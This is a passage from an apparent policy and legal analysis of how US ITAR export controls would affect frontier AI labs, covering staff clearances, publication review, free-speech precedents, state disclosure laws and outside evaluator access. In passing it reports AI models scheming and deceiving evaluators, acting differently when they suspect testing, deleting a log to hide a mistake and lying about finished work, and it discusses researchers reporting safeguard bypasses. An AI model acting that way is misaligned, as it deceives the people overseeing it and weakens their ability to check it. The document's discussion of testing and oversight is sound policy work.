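The figures for the first two layouts apply if the model itself is unclassified and not on the Munitions List. If the State Department listed it, the 66 visa holders would still need licences or have to stop work.

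At the current average wait for Top Secret clearance, about eight months, clearing 92 people would involve about 61 years of combined waiting. Applicants could keep working on the model during that time in the other layouts, but in a wholly cleared lab they would need interim clearances to do so. Each new recruit to a wholly cleared lab would face the same wait.

Employment law makes an exception for discrimination that another law requires. That exception would cover some of this exclusion, but the lab would first need a reason for every job to involve classified information. The government can't simply classify privately developed weights, so it would probably have to fund or take control of the work, or Congress would have to change the law.

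Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that researchers should hold clearances and work in secure government-style facilities, with the models in data centres cut off from outside networks. He warned that China would otherwise steal the weights and the research ideas behind them, and that a private company couldn't stop a determined state without government help.

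His strongest point is the one about ideas. A small cleared team protects the government's secrets but not a training method that 190 other people know. If such a method could save a rival years of work, guarding only the weights would leave much of the value exposed. A wholly cleared lab would also let researchers discuss classified threats with any colleague who needed to know, without first preparing a censored version.

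Clearances don't make people trustworthy. Edward Snowden held one when he copied a huge number of intelligence files in 2013. A fully cleared lab would also struggle to run a public chatbot, because every server holding classified weights would have to be in an approved facility and run by cleared administrators. The lab might have to give up its commercial business or build a separate, weaker model for its customers.

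For a lab that mainly sells to the public, it makes sense to start with a small cleared team and add an evaluation site once classified tests are frequent enough to keep it in regular use. Clearing the whole lab makes sense only if theft would be catastrophic and tighter limits on copying weights and sharing research couldn't prevent it. Even then, the government would have to decide whether losing more than half of a group like this one would slow American research more than the added secrecy would slow its rivals.

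## Publishing papers and releasing weights

A lab can export controlled information to the whole world by posting a paper, even if it has kept that information from every unlicensed colleague. ITAR doesn't control information in the public domain, which means information that the public can get through certain recognised routes, even if someone owns the copyright. Anyone may share a document that is properly in the public domain, but it is harder to say whether a lab may put controlled information there without asking permission first.

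### How information reaches the public domain

Oklahoma State University lists many of the routes in its guidance for researchers. There are eight in all:

- sales at newsstands and bookstores;
- subscriptions open to anyone;
- second-class mailing privileges, an old postal rate for periodicals;
- libraries open to the public;
- patents available at any patent office;
- unlimited distribution at a conference or similar event in the United States that the public can generally attend;
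- public release in any form, after the responsible government agency approves it;
- fundamental research at accredited American universities.

The internet isn't on the list, though AI researchers publish almost everything there. According to Export Law Blog, a critic of the State Department's approach, DDTC once took the position that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain. A lab could argue that a free preprint server is a kind of library, but DDTC might reject that argument. A conference talk in Seoul wouldn't count, because the conference must be in the United States.

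Commerce's rules suit AI research much better than ITAR does. They treat posting on a public web page as publication, and they treat sending a manuscript to co-authors, editors and reviewers the same way if the intention is to publish it. ITAR has no equivalent provision for manuscripts. Many conference reviewers are foreign persons, so a lab under ITAR would have to finish its export review before submitting a paper.

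### Whether a lab may publish without approval

ITAR's text on the public domain can be read in two ways. Under the first reading, a lab that sells controlled data in a bookstore has put it in the public domain, so the data no longer needs a license. Under the second, which the State Department favours, only lawfully published information is in the public domain, and publishing controlled data is itself an unlicensed export.

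An older version of ITAR had a footnote that made publishers responsible for getting approval. Justice Department lawyers warned from 1978 onwards that requiring permission to publish could violate the First Amendment, and the State Department deleted the footnote in 1984. The State Department (2015) later proposed new definitions under which, according to Jones Day's *Top Three Revisions to Key ITAR Definitions Proposed by Department of State* (2015), information would enter the public domain only if certain agencies or officials had approved its release in advance, and releasing it without approval would be a violation. State maintained that this requirement wasn't new. It left the wording out of the definitions it adopted in 2016, so the old text remains, and so does the disagreement over requiring approval.

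A lab that wanted certainty would ask for approval under section 125.4(b)(13), which exempts technical data that the agency responsible for the subject (the "cognizant" agency) has cleared for unlimited distribution. In the eCFR text, this is the only general exemption for technical data that also applies to China and the other section 126.1 countries. The Pentagon is the obvious agency to ask about a missile built under a Pentagon contract. No agency is an obvious choice for a chatbot that a company built with its own money, so State would need to name one if it listed such models.

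### Fundamental research

Fundamental research means basic or applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. According to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, ITAR limits this category to research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, while Commerce's rules also cover research elsewhere. A company's safety team could therefore qualify under Commerce's rules if it was free to publish its results. It couldn't qualify under ITAR, even if it did the same work as a university group and published all of it.

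A lab might respond by doing more research with universities, but the work would stop being fundamental research if the contract let the lab veto publication. The fundamental research provision also exempts only the results, so if the lab lent a listed model to a professor, a foreign graduate student could not open the weights just because the group planned to publish.

### Taking three releases through review

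ITAR doesn't prescribe a publication review, so a lab would have to design its own. The examples below follow a hypothetical lab whose main model is on the Munitions List. The working times are assumptions.

Four researchers write a safety paper reporting that the listed model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. They mark every passage that draws on the model, and a colleague from another project compares those passages with the lab's inventory. An export lawyer decides the doubtful ones, and the empowered official signs off. The researchers remove the exact prompts that trigger the behaviour, the training change that reduced it, and the code for running the test on the listed model. They keep the idea, the mathematics and the full results from a public model. They could probably also keep one overall score for the listed model, because ITAR excludes general descriptions of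 a system.

If the authors wanted to keep the prompts in the paper, the lab would need approval. The University of Tennessee at Martin's *Licenses and Exclusions* tells researchers that an export licence can be expected to take two or three months or more. A request to release data to everyone could well take longer, and the authors would probably miss the conference deadline.

A **system card** is the report a lab publishes with a new model about its abilities, tests and safeguards. If a draft includes 80 of the model's answers, 15 of them about weapons, subject experts check those 15 because a model's answer can itself be technical data, as Just Security argues. At two hours each, that takes 30 hours. The lab removes the dangerous details and its filter settings, and replaces exact weapons scores with the safety threshold the model reached. If government testers contributed classified findings,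 their agency must also clear the wording.

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download and run it. Reviewers can't cut dangerous material from a file of weights as they could from a paper, and outsiders can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The review therefore has to test what the model could do after someone has tried hard to misuse it. Even if the lab's executives approved the release, they would need the government's permission to send the file to every country, including those under the policy of denial.

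| Release | Who signs off | What the lab cuts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety paper | Second researcher, export lawyer, empowered official | Prompts, training details and code for the listed model | Two weeks, or several months if the lab seeks approval for the full version |
| System card | Head of safeguards, weapons experts, export lawyer, empowered official | Weapons answers, exact scores and filter settings | Three weeks, alongside final testing |
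| Listed weights | Chief executive, empowered official, then the government | Nothing, because the file can't be partly released | No fixed limit |

The lab could instead release a smaller model that fell below the listed capability level. Doing so might take a few weeks of testing. Commerce's entry 4E091 would have avoided the problem by exempting published weights.

A ban on open release would affect some companies far more than others. When the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

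### When encryption was a munition

The best historical evidence about publishing under ITAR comes from encryption. Until 1996 the Munitions List covered most software that could keep messages secret. The State Department regarded this software as a defense article in its own right, so it said the public-domain exclusion did not apply.

The rules could oddly treat the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1994, an engineer named Phil Karn asked State about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed at the back. State ruled that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and State ruled that the disk was a munition. He sued and lost in a federal district court in 1996. The judge held that the Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing State's listing of the disk as a munition. He also rejected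 the First Amendment claim, reasoning that even if the code was speech, the government was regulating what the software could do and not the ideas in it. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, and the case ended without a higher court deciding whether State could lawfully treat the book and the disk differently.

In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP took advantage of US export rules that treated printed source code differently from electronic copies. They took the code out of the country as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. This would be impractical for a frontier model, because a trillion two-byte weights printed in hexadecimal would fill about 1.3 billion pages at 3,000 characters per page.

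In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department initially treated both as munitions, and stopped treating the paper as one only after he sued in 1995. The district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that ITAR's licensing of it was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking.

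In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to Commerce's list. Commerce still required licences and refused to treat encryption code on the internet as published, so Bernstein continued his case against the new rules. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him 2–1 in May 1999. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding applications, and that courts couldn't review a refusal. Its ruling covered only source code. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the larger panel never ruled.

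Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his course website. The district court ruled against him because it considered code mainly a tool. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

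These cases are weaker precedent than their reputation suggests. The strongest ruling against the licensing system no longer has legal force, and the surviving appellate decision concerns code that people can read. It's also hard to say how much the lawsuits changed policy, because software companies were lobbying for relief at the same time and foreign firms already sold strong encryption.

The relaxed rule of 2000 may be more useful to AI policy than the judgments. It let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government of the web address. Under a similar rule for weights, officials would learn of a release but couldn't delay it indefinitely. For a model with a serious offensive capability, though, a notice sent on the day of release would come too late.

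### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol until the department decided whether they were technical data. By then people had reportedly downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online elsewhere.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015. A district judge refused to let it repost its gun files while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit agreed 2–1 in 2016. The majority reasoned that the company could publish later if it won, but nobody could recall files already posted if the government won. It didn't decide the First Amendment question. A lab that sued for permission to release weights would face the same reasoning, and even if it won, its model would be outdated by then.

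The State Department settled a lawsuit over 3D-printable gun files in 2018 and agreed to allow their publication, but several state governments sued to stop it. Control over most of these files moved to the Commerce Department in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that courts couldn't review the move. Commerce wrote an exception into its rule on published information, so it still controls printer-ready gun files posted online. Moving control of model weights from State to Commerce would therefore not guarantee that a lab could publish them.

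In a separate dispute, Defense Distributed challenged a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to distribute files for printing firearms to people who aren't licensed gun manufacturers (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the challenge on February 12, 2026. Krause (2026) acknowledges in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the dispute breaks new ground on how far the Constitution protects code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court found that code can be protected speech, but that the company hadn't presented enough facts to show that its code was expressive.

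The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, according to Josh C's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. In their August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) argue that the appeals courts now disagree, and ask whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something or only code with further signs of expression. A lab would find the stricter test hard to meet for weights, because it would have to explain what a file of a trillion numbers expresses.

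### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights mostly aren't protected speech. People use source code to explain ideas to one another, and a programmer can learn how the encryption program Snuffle scrambles a message by reading its code. Weights mainly give instructions to a machine, and reading them won't teach her how the model writes a poem.

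Researchers do learn from weights, however. They trace which parts of the network respond to a particular idea and publish what they find, so for them, sharing weights is a way of sharing scientific evidence. That argument is reasonable, but it is more persuasive for a release to researchers than for an unlimited one, since most people who download a model only want to run it.

The case for protection also draws on what models produce. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's behaviour. For the second claim it cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as potentially expressive. But Justice Barrett questioned in that case whether the protection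 would still apply if a company left those choices to an AI. A model's developers don't choose its individual answers, and often can't predict them.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. In its example, ChatGPT says Paul is its favorite Beatle. Everyone at OpenAI might disagree, so the answer is hard to regard as one person's message to another. The article still accepts that some laws about weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

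Besides its legal argument, EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, makes the practical argument that controls on language models would deprive ordinary users of tools they need to communicate and would not make anyone safer. CDT (2024), another digital-rights group, told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might require the government to adapt its policies on open models.

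Even if a court accepts that weights are speech, the government may still regulate what they do, as opposed to the ideas in them, if it has an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule to stop the spread of a model that can hack into power stations could meet that test, but a rule covering every large model would be much harder to justify. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

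A research paper has a far stronger claim to First Amendment protection than the weights it describes, because a paper is clearly speech and courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional. To block publication, the government would need to show something close to an immediate threat to national security, which would be difficult for a general paper on how models deceive people.

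Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes a way around the uncertainty. He thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The usual protections come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. ITAR lacks all of them:

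| Protection | ITAR's present position |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for refusing a licence | State may refuse whenever it considers this "otherwise advisable" |
| A prompt decision | No binding deadline for a final ruling on whether ITAR covers an item |
| Review by a court | The statute bars review of what State puts on the list |
| The government must justify a refusal | The applicant must persuade State |

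The government would lose some speed and secrecy by adding these protections. Officials would have to explain to a judge why a model was dangerous, perhaps in a closed hearing, and might have only weeks to prepare. But a refusal would be more likely to survive a lawsuit. Even if courts eventually decided that weights aren't speech, labs would have gained a fairer process.

Federal policy was moving away from clear public standards in late 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's arrangement for reviewing new models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so it was unclear even which models were covered.

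### After the weights are public

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

The clearest point of control is just before release, while one company still holds the file, because release can't be reversed. If the State Department listed a model a week after its publication, the lab could take down its own copy but not a copy on a server in Shenzhen.

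Controlling computer chips is another option, because weights are useless without hardware to run them. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would reduce that to seven, with some loss of quality. Chip controls can limit how many copies of a model a foreign agency runs, or how much further training it does, but they can't reliably stop a small group from running one copy.

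Controls can also cover technical assistance. An American company that adapted a public model to guide a foreign army's listed missile would probably be providing a defense service, even though everyone already had the original weights. This would stop law-abiding American experts from giving such help, but foreign experts could still adapt the same model themselves.

### State laws that require disclosure

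While ITAR would restrict what a lab published, several states require labs to publish more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028.

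Federal law would prevail in a direct conflict, but one would be rare. SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer has to describe each kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 also allowed developers to redact information that federal law controls.

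A lab could therefore comply with every requirement and still tell the public very little. Suppose the lab promises in its framework to delay any model that can carry out a particular step in making a nerve agent. If ITAR covers the description of that step, the public would read only that the lab will delay any model that reaches a redacted threshold. Readers couldn't tell whether the threshold was sensible or whether a model had reached it. An auditor who could lawfully see the full text could check both, so the Illinois requirement would matter more as labs redacted more.

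The deadlines for safety disclosures could cause more trouble than their content. California generally requires a report on a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York will require one within 72 hours, while approval to release technical data could take months. A confidential report to a state agency isn't an export by itself, but the lab would need to confirm that the officials who read it were US persons. The system card is harder because California requires it to be public by the time the model launches. The lab would have to launch with a heavily redacted version or wait for approval.

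The First Amendment may also limit laws that require AI companies to disclose information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that these laws could violate companies' right not to speak, and points to California as an early test. A lab might invoke the First Amendment in separate cases against federal restrictions on publishing and California's disclosure requirements.

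### What a lab could still publish

If ITAR covered only the most capable models, a lab could still publish without approval its general methods, its experiments on public models, and any model below the listed level. Its foreign researchers could do most of this work, as long as they didn't need a listed model for it.

The lab would have to withhold details that would let others reproduce its work on the listed model. Reviewers would also need to compare each paper with earlier ones, because papers that are harmless individually might together reveal a complete training recipe.

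A cautious lab would probably cut more from its papers than the law required, because it could be penalized for a wrong approval but would lose almost nothing from a needless cut. To counter this, the lab could require reviewers to give a written reason for each cut, let authors appeal to someone outside the export team, and publish the number of papers it delayed or withheld.

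## Giving outside evaluators access

Frontier labs let outside evaluators test their models, often before release. The evaluators measure what a model can do, try to break its safeguards, and look for signs that it deceives people. Many of them are foreign persons and most have only a few weeks to test, so adding model weights to the Munitions List could unintentionally stop some of this testing.

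### What evaluators get to see

In a black-box test, the evaluator sends questions and sees only the answers. This shows what a model does but often not why. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI agents, about four weeks of access to GPT-5 before its release. METR could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it generates while working towards an answer, and check them for signs that the model was treating the task as a test.

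Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card in May 2025.

Governments test models too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that CAISI has also examined what models can do with their safeguards removed. Such tests show what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards.

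*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing systems before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In 2025, OpenAI let the UK institute switch off individual safeguards and read the reasoning of the system that screened for biological misuse.

The right-hand column below assumes that State has listed the model and that some of the evaluators are foreign persons.

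| Access | What it reveals | Likely position under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Abilities and faults that a user could meet | Weapons answers may be technical data; ordinary answers probably aren't |
| Safeguards switched off | What a successful attacker would get | The same, but with many more weapons answers |
| Reasoning traces | How the model reached an answer | Possibly technical data about the model |
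| Further training | How easily someone could retrain the model for misuse | Assistance with modifying a defense article |
| Weights | The model's internal activity | An export if a copy goes abroad, and probably also if a foreign person in the United States can open the file |
| Internal documents and staff | Training methods and known faults | Mostly technical data |

### The 30-day government review

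President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their hacking ability. The order doesn't mention biological or chemical abilities, so a model that is dangerous only in those ways might not be covered.

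Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". This period ends when those partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as ending with public release. If a lab planned to release a model to partners on May 1 and to the public on June 1, the government's 30 days would begin around April 1.

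The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review is, given the letter Anthropic received ten days later. Anthropic had already given officials a preview of its model, so a lab that takes part could still receive a similar letter.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta went to Washington on August 4 to review a draft of the White House's framework for testing AI models, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). By then Google had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. The White House finalised the framework later in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

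Federal review of models could continue almost unchanged under ITAR. Federal agencies are US persons, so a lab that gave NSA or CAISI a listed model inside the United States would not be exporting it. ITAR would mainly affect evaluators outside the US government.

### When help with testing becomes a defense service

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco calls an evaluator in London and explains which settings make a listed model use its tools properly. She has provided a defense service, because the definition in eCFR's *Defense service* covers help with testing and operation. The State Department said in the Federal Register (2025) that it regulates such services partly to control how American expertise is used abroad.

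The law is less clear if the lab gives the evaluator a password without any guidance. The lab could argue that it has not assisted the evaluator. The State Department could answthat running the model for the evaluator on the lab's servers is itself assistance. A cautious lab might at least stop its engineers from talking to foreign evaluators, but this would make the tests worse. Models often do badly until someone finds the right tools and instructions for them, so an evaluator working without help may report that a model can't do something when it can.

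Information going from the evaluator to the lab causes less trouble. A British evaluator who tells an American lab what he found is not providing a defense service, because the definition covers only help given to foreign persons. The lab might still disclose technical data in its follow-up questions.

The definition could change. In July 2024 the State Department proposed a new one that would have described certain military, cyber and intelligence services in detail, including some that ITAR didn't yet control. As of June 2026, the old definition was still in force.

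### What an assistance agreement contains

A lab would normally get permission through a technical assistance agreement, a contract with the foreign evaluator that State must approve. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) and its 2017 edition, the agreement must cover the following, as precisely as possible:

- the defense articles that the lab will export;
- the assistance and technical data it will provide;
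- how long the agreement lasts;
- the countries involved.

The agreement also names its signatories and covers employees who hold other nationalities. The foreign evaluator can take responsibility for screening those employees, or the agreement can list their nationalities for State to approve. The lab sends an explanatory letter with the application. FindLaw's *Clauses required both in manufacturing license agreements and technical assistance agreements* shows that some obligations to the US government outlast the agreement.

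DDTC sends the agreement to other State Department offices and may ask the Pentagon for a technical assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). It then approves the application, approves it with conditions, returns it for correction or denies it. An agreement can run for ten years. Sending the weights would generally require a separate licence. The lab could then teach the recipient basic operation without an agreement, according to CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for training and military service*.

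Precise descriptions work better for turbine blades than for testing, because an evaluator can't know in advance what he will find. For example, an agreement might cover hacking tests, and during one of them the model might delete a log to hide a mistake. The evaluator would then ask how the lab trained the model to report errors. If the agreement didn't mention training methods, the lab's engineer couldn't answer until the State Department approved an amendment.

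### First case: an American non-profit with mixed staff

A non-profit in California has a ten-person team. Six are US persons, and the other four are British, German, Indian and Chinese citizens on work visas. A lab offers the team access to a listed model from March 1 and plans to release the model on March 31.

The lab can give the non-profit access without a licence, because the non-profit is a US person. But the non-profit would need licences before showing technical data to its four visa holders. Assume it has already registered with DDTC and takes a week to prepare the applications.

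The calendar uses a processing time of 43 days, an average that a US official cited in September 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The official was comparing it with applications involving South Korea, which averaged 39 days over three years.

| Date | Model not listed | Model listed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | All ten people start | Six people start |
| March 8 | Testing continues | The non-profit applies for its British, German and Indian staff |
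| March 31 | The lab releases the model, with the full team's findings | The lab releases the model, with findings from six people |
| April 20 | | The three licences arrive, if State takes the average time |

The listing would cut the team's access from 300 person-days to 180. The Chinese researcher would probably never get a licence because of the policy of denial. An incomplete application could cause further delay. DDTC sent back roughly 28% of the South Korean applications, mostly for missing information, and denied only three.

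The delay would matter less for the next model if the licences also covered later models from the same lab, because nine people could start on the first day. The risk of a large fine for leaving a transcript in a shared folder might be a harder problem for a small organisation. The organisation might assign only US persons to this work, or stop doing it.

### Second case: the UK institute

Suppose the lab also offers the model to the UK AI Security Institute on March 1, and the two spend two weeks drafting an assistance agreement. State has to process British applications faster than most, with a target of 30 days if an application relates to an agreement between governments and 45 days otherwise. Over a three-month period, State averaged 16.6 days for British and Australian requests that were ineligible for the exemption described below.

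| Date | With an assistance agreement | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The parties start drafting | The institute starts testing |
| March 15 | The lab files the application | Testing continues |
| March 31 | The lab releases the model untested by the institute | The lab releases the model with the institute's findings |
| April 1 | Approval, at the 16.6-day average | |
| April 14 | Approval, if State takes 30 days | |
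| April 29 | Approval, if State takes 45 days | |

Even at the fastest of these speeds, approval comes a day late. The average is also based on ordinary defense trade, and the State Department might take longer to review the first frontier model it received. As with the non-profit, a long agreement covering future models could limit the loss to one test.

The UK AI Security Institute can lose access to models even without an export rule. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers saw them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By October 11 the administration had dropped its request, according to a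 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models. Under ITAR, a similar request would have legal force and would be much harder to reverse in a few weeks.

### Would the exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom help?

Section 126.7 of ITAR removes the licence requirement for many transfers among the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* requires each party to be a registered US person, a national government department of one of the three countries, or an "Authorized User", meaning a British or Australian body that the governments have vetted.

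The UK's AI Security Institute seems to qualify because it is a directorate of a national department, and State confirmed in December 2025 that such departments don't need to be on the list of Authorized Users. A private British evaluator would have to join the list, which had more than 700 members by then. If the institute hired a biosecurity consultancy that wasn't on the list, the whole transaction would no longer qualify. The institute's staff would also have to stay in the three countries while they worked on the model, even if they were only checking results.

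The biggest obstacle is the Excluded Technology List, which names the defense articles and services that the exemption doesn't cover (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*). State has excluded all technical data in the Munitions List's nuclear weapons category, so a lab probably couldn't use the exemption to share a nuclear answer key. About 18% of the licence requests for Britain and Australia in State's three-month sample involved excluded items.

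If State listed frontier weights, it would also have to decide whether to exclude them from the exemption. The reasons for listing a model would also be reasons for excluding it. State has kept another entry on the exclusion list because it considered continued review necessary to protect critical technologies. It could easily take the same view of a model such as Mythos 5, which would make the exemption useless for the tests that matter most.

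The exemption also has a value limit, generally $100 million for a sale to Britain. An evaluator's use of a model on the lab's servers would be worth far less. A full copy of weights that cost $1 billion to train might exceed the limit, depending on how State valued it.

Staff of other nationalities need separate treatment. A British team of 12 might include eight Britons, two French citizens, one Indian citizen and one person with both British and Indian nationality. Under eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, the French staff need no further approval if they are regular employees, work in an eligible country and have signed any required nondisclosure agreement. This rule covers people who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, so it doesn't cover the two staff with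 Indian nationality.

The two people with Indian nationality don't meet that test. Another part of section 126.18 might cover them if they had British security clearances or the institute had screened them for ties to countries such as China. But that part applies only where domestic law prevents the institute from using the nationality test. It also mentions defense articles and technical data but not defense services, so the two might be allowed to read a transcript but not to get help from the lab's engineers.

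The institute would need another American approval to share the lab's technical data with its counterparts in France or Japan. Without it, an international group of testing bodies could end up comparing general conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

### People who report broken safeguards

Some of the most useful findings come from researchers who have no agreement with the lab. They send the lab the prompt that got past its safeguards, the model's answer and perhaps a theory of what went wrong. Amazon's researchers did this kind of work on Fable 5, and their report led to the June order. Anthropic later opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways around that model's cybersecurity safeguards.

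The model's answer is the most likely part of such a report to be controlled. If it contains unpublished weapons know-how, it may be technical data regardless of how the researcher got it. The prompt is a harder case. The State Department could argue that it is information required to operate a listed model. The researcher could reply that people operate the model every day without the prompt, and that it reveals nothing about how the lab built the model.

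When a Canadian in Toronto finds a filter bypass and reports it to a lab in San Francisco, her report isn't an export from the United States, but the lab's reply could be. If the lab's engineer explains why the filter failed and asks her to try the repaired version, he may be disclosing technical data and assisting with a test. The lab's safest reply would be to thank her and say nothing more, but then it would lose the help of the person most likely to notice if the repair didn't work.

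Reproducing a finding raises similar problems. An American researcher might send a prompt and its output to a colleague in Berlin to check that the bypass is real. Sending only the prompt would carry less legal risk, since the colleague could generate the answer himself. But if that answer contained technical data, the lab might have exported it to Germany when its servers replied.

Removing the dangerous details from reports would help only to a point. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria: how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass works for, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. Someone has to read the full output to judge the ability gained and the effort still needed. Anthropic also plans to monitor reports around the clock. A lab with a listed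 model would need eligible staff on every shift and couldn't simply send the night's reports to an office in Dublin.

The countries that agreed to the 2013 controls on intrusion software changed them in 2017 to exempt the disclosure of vulnerabilities. ITAR has no such exemption, but the State Department could write a similar one into a Munitions List entry for models. It would let researchers and labs exchange what they need to confirm and repair a fault, but would not let them publish weapons instructions.

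### Testing by government, by outsiders, or by both

There are good reasons to leave some tests to the government. Intelligence agencies know which systems foreign hackers are attacking and which weapons problems foreign programmes have failed to solve, so they can write more realistic tests than outsiders can. A lab also can't train its model to pass a classified test it has never seen. And fewer people would hold transcripts from models with their safeguards switched off, which may be the most dangerous documents in the process.

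A government tester can be wrong, and secrecy makes its mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA Director both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it. The order's tests also concentrate on hacking, so they might not have found the deception that Apollo reported in an early version of Claude Opus 4.

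Outside evaluators can also help officials decide whether a control is worth having. Hoefer distinguishes controlling any model with a sensitive ability from controlling only models that add to what an adversary could already do. The second policy requires knowing what other models can do. The UK institute has made such comparisons, and found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. If officials denied the institute access, they could lose evidence of how quickly a control was becoming pointless.

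Private evaluators are not fully independent either. They usually depend on labs for access and sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it. Under ITAR, they would also need approval from a second organisation, which might have its own reasons to withhold a finding.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. The centres would give a second opinion on classified tests, which would take some extra time, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres depend on government contracts, so they are a better check on labs than on the government.

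Dividing the tests by content would keep more of the benefits of both. Government testers and the research centres could handle classified hacking and weapons tests. Private and foreign evaluators could test for deception, sabotage and resistance to oversight, using a model on the lab's American servers with answers about weapons filtered out. A transcript of a model lying about finishing a spreadsheet, for example, is unlikely to contain information that would help someone build a missile.

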